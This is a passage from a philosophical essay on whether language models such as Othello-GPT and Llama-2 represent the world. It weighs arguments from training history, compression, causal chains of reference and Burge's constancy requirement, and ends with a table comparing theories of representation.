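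Judges also reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favor "Sydney". The reward depends on the fact only through the judges' beliefs, much as the frog's response depends on the fly only through the retinal image. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges who look things up are usually right because of how the world is, so the facts explain most of the rewards. That reply is weaker wherever the judges share a mistake.

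Søgaard raises another objection to the view. Suppose that a base model is already so good at dialogue that training on ratings changes none of its weights. On this view, the model trained on ratings would have states about the world and the original would not, although their weights are identical. If people then copied both files many times, whether a copy understood language would depend on which file it came from, which Søgaard finds absurd.

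Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a more extreme case, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained assistant. They say the network's states would have no content, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. A short period of further training could start to supply that history.

This isn't as strange as Søgaard suggests. A perfect forgery of a banknote is a forgery only because of its history. But if content depends on history in this way, no probe or edit to the activations can detect content, and content can't explain any difference in what the two copies do. It would then be of little use to researchers who want to know why a model gives a certain answer.

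Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that next-word training can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe states of the world than there are states. If 200 countries each appeared in 500 types of sentence whose endings depended on the country's climate, a table of every ending would need 100,000 entries. A model that stored a climate for each country and a rule for each type of sentence would need only 700. Training favors the compact solution, so it would favor internal states that stand for the climate.

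Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about physics textbooks, whose text a model could predict better if it had some grasp of physics. They argue that training may therefore select a state because it tracks the world, even if tracking the world is only a means to predicting words.

The argument from compression explains why a model would have a hidden variable with one value per country, but it doesn't show that the variable is the climate. The variable might instead stand for the topics people raise when they write about a country, and the table would shrink just as much. The time of year that explains the circle of months has the same ambiguity. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to hold only in limited domains, and their best example is Othello, where fixed rules tie every legal move to the board.

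### Writers as a link to the world

The octopus argument assumes that the listener has no connection to coconuts. Several philosophers reply that it has an indirect one, because people see coconuts and write about them, and the model learns from what they write. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people are often in no better position. Most have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they learned of it from others. A language model would be connected to things in the same way.

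Text also resembles in some ways the events it reports. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them, and words for closely related things tend to appear close together in a sentence.

A state can carry information about a thing without being caused by it. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, in which falling air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings on a storm. People can learn about the storm from the barometer, although the storm neither causes the reading nor results from it.

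Williams replies in a footnote that words are often "radically decoupled" from what they refer to, because people write about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible or fictional. Smoke usually appears near a fire, but the word "coconut" usually appears with no coconut nearby, since the writer may be copying out a recipe or describing a desert island in a novel. He claims only that this is a serious obstacle to the indirect chain, not that it refutes it.

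The obstacle is more serious for some properties than for others. A state in a model is a poor sign that there is a coconut near the writer, but a city's latitude doesn't depend on where or when someone writes about it. Sentences about the heat in Lagos carry information about where Lagos is even if they were written in Oslo, and so, to some extent, do novels set there. Years of death and positions of stars don't depend on the writer's situation either, so Williams's reply does little to weaken the connection in the studies of cities, dates and stars. This doesn't settle whether the connection is enough.

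Some philosophers think text is enough to connect a model to the world, at least for its words. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to when someone first gave it, even if later speakers know almost nothing about the bearer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how others have extended this argument to models, which pick up names from text by people already in the chain. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. One proposed answer is that a model's design, which makes it continue existing patterns of use, can replace the intention. Another is that mechanical repetition is enough.

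If this is right, the word "Istanbul" in a model's output refers to Istanbul whatever the model's activations look like. Søgaard argues that a theory that counts this as understanding is too generous, because even a model that has learned only that a capital letter often follows a period has a causal connection to all the text it was trained on. The theory also can't settle whether a direction in Llama-2's activations stands for latitude, because the causal chain that gives "Istanbul" its reference doesn't run through that direction in particular.

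### The city or the pattern of use

The tokens that reach a model depend on the city, people's dealings with it, and the ways they write about it. The model's state correlates with all three, and the question of which one it is about is the distality problem again.

Perceptual constancy helps show whether a frog's internal state represents an object or only the stimulation of its senses. It helps less with a language model. The way people write about Istanbul also extends beyond any one prompt, across millions of documents, so a state that stays the same across prompts could represent either that pattern of writing or the city itself.

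A closer comparison than the frog is a person who has seen the world only in paintings from a single school. She might recognize a mountain from any angle and in any light, but she might still be recognizing the school's way of painting mountains rather than mountains themselves.

Names such as Istanbul and Constantinople can help distinguish a representation of a city from a representation of how its name is used, because the two names refer to the same city but are used differently. Two places that people wrote about in exactly the same way would not help, because no reader, human or not, could tell them apart.

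Burge's argument from animal life, applied to a base model, favors the view that these structures are about text. Flies and mates mattered to animals before they could perceive, but the only thing that made a difference to the model during training was whether it predicted the next token. Cities figured in training only through patterns of word use, which figured in every step.

A follower of Burge would therefore probably say that a text-only model registers information about cities without representing them. Vision science needs the notion of seeing correctly, but an engineer can explain how training shapes a model by mentioning only its errors in predicting the next token. That explanation doesn't need to mention whether a latitude is accurate, which a researcher checks when scoring the probe.

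Researchers have begun to explain some mistakes in ways that weaken this position. Beckmann and colleagues trace the taxi network's illegal turns to an error about which corner the taxi is at, and this explanation predicts which wrong turns the network will make. Burge could reply that the moves determine the corner, so the network computes the corner without representing it. But the claim that accuracy plays no part in the explanation is harder to defend for this network than for Llama-2.

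### What other theories say

Burge's theory is unusually demanding because it requires constancy. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy theories that define representation by information, causal powers, patterns of reasoning, structure and selection. None of these theories requires constancy. The table applies the main ones, along with Burge's, to one case with strong evidence and one with mixed evidence.

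| What a theory requires of a state | Board position in Othello-GPT | A city's latitude in the Llama-2 base models |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the thing | yes | yes, but so do word vectors and the spelling of names |
| The model also relies on that information | yes | partly, for words that depend on climate or region |
| The model exploits a structural match with the thing | probably | unknown, because nobody has tested the rival match |
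| Training selected the state for tracking the thing | yes, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière | doubtful, because no raters judged its answers |
| It belongs to a perceptual system with constancies | no | no |

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A probe can predict something about a town's latitude from the letters "-heim" in its name, but few people would say that the letters represent a latitude. The other theories of representation differ on whether Llama-2 represents the world, mainly because they require evidence that researchers don't yet have.

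Another family of theories would reject the choice between world and text. On these views, the meaning of an expression is its role among other expressions, such as what follows from it and what it rules out. Millière and Buckner cite Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who argue that models learn such roles from text, and that many meaningful terms, like "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have no clear referent anyway. A shared state for "Santa Claus" and "Père Noël" would then be enough to capture their meaning. But the philosopher Ned Block, who developed a leading version of the theory, included links to the senses and to action in an expression's role, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. The theory also seems to fit latitude poorly, since a town has a latitude whether or not anybody has drawn an inference about it.

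Millière and Buckner report more agreement on what a representation needs than on which models have one. A representation has to carry information about a thing, the system has to use that information, and some standard has to determine when the representation is wrong. By these criteria, they treat Othello-GPT as close to an ideal example of a world model in a minimal sense. They think it may fail stricter definitions, because it seems to rely on many local rules and there is no evidence that it uses its board to play out sequences of moves before choosing one. They call it "more controversial" whether large language models exploit matches with structures in the real world.

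The test for misrepresentation checks that a state is wrong and that correcting it improves the model's answers. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe should read "plural" from the state for the subject, and changing that state to "singular" should make the model write the right verb. The test works only once we have a theory of what the state is supposed to track, because it doesn't supply its own standard of correctness.

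The same test would work for cities. A researcher would find cities that the model assigns to the wrong country, check whether the probe also places them there, and then move the model's internal states for those cities to the true location. Chen and colleagues tried to correct GPT-Neo and mostly failed, but this counts against misrepresentation only if the probe had put those cities in the wrong place before the correction.
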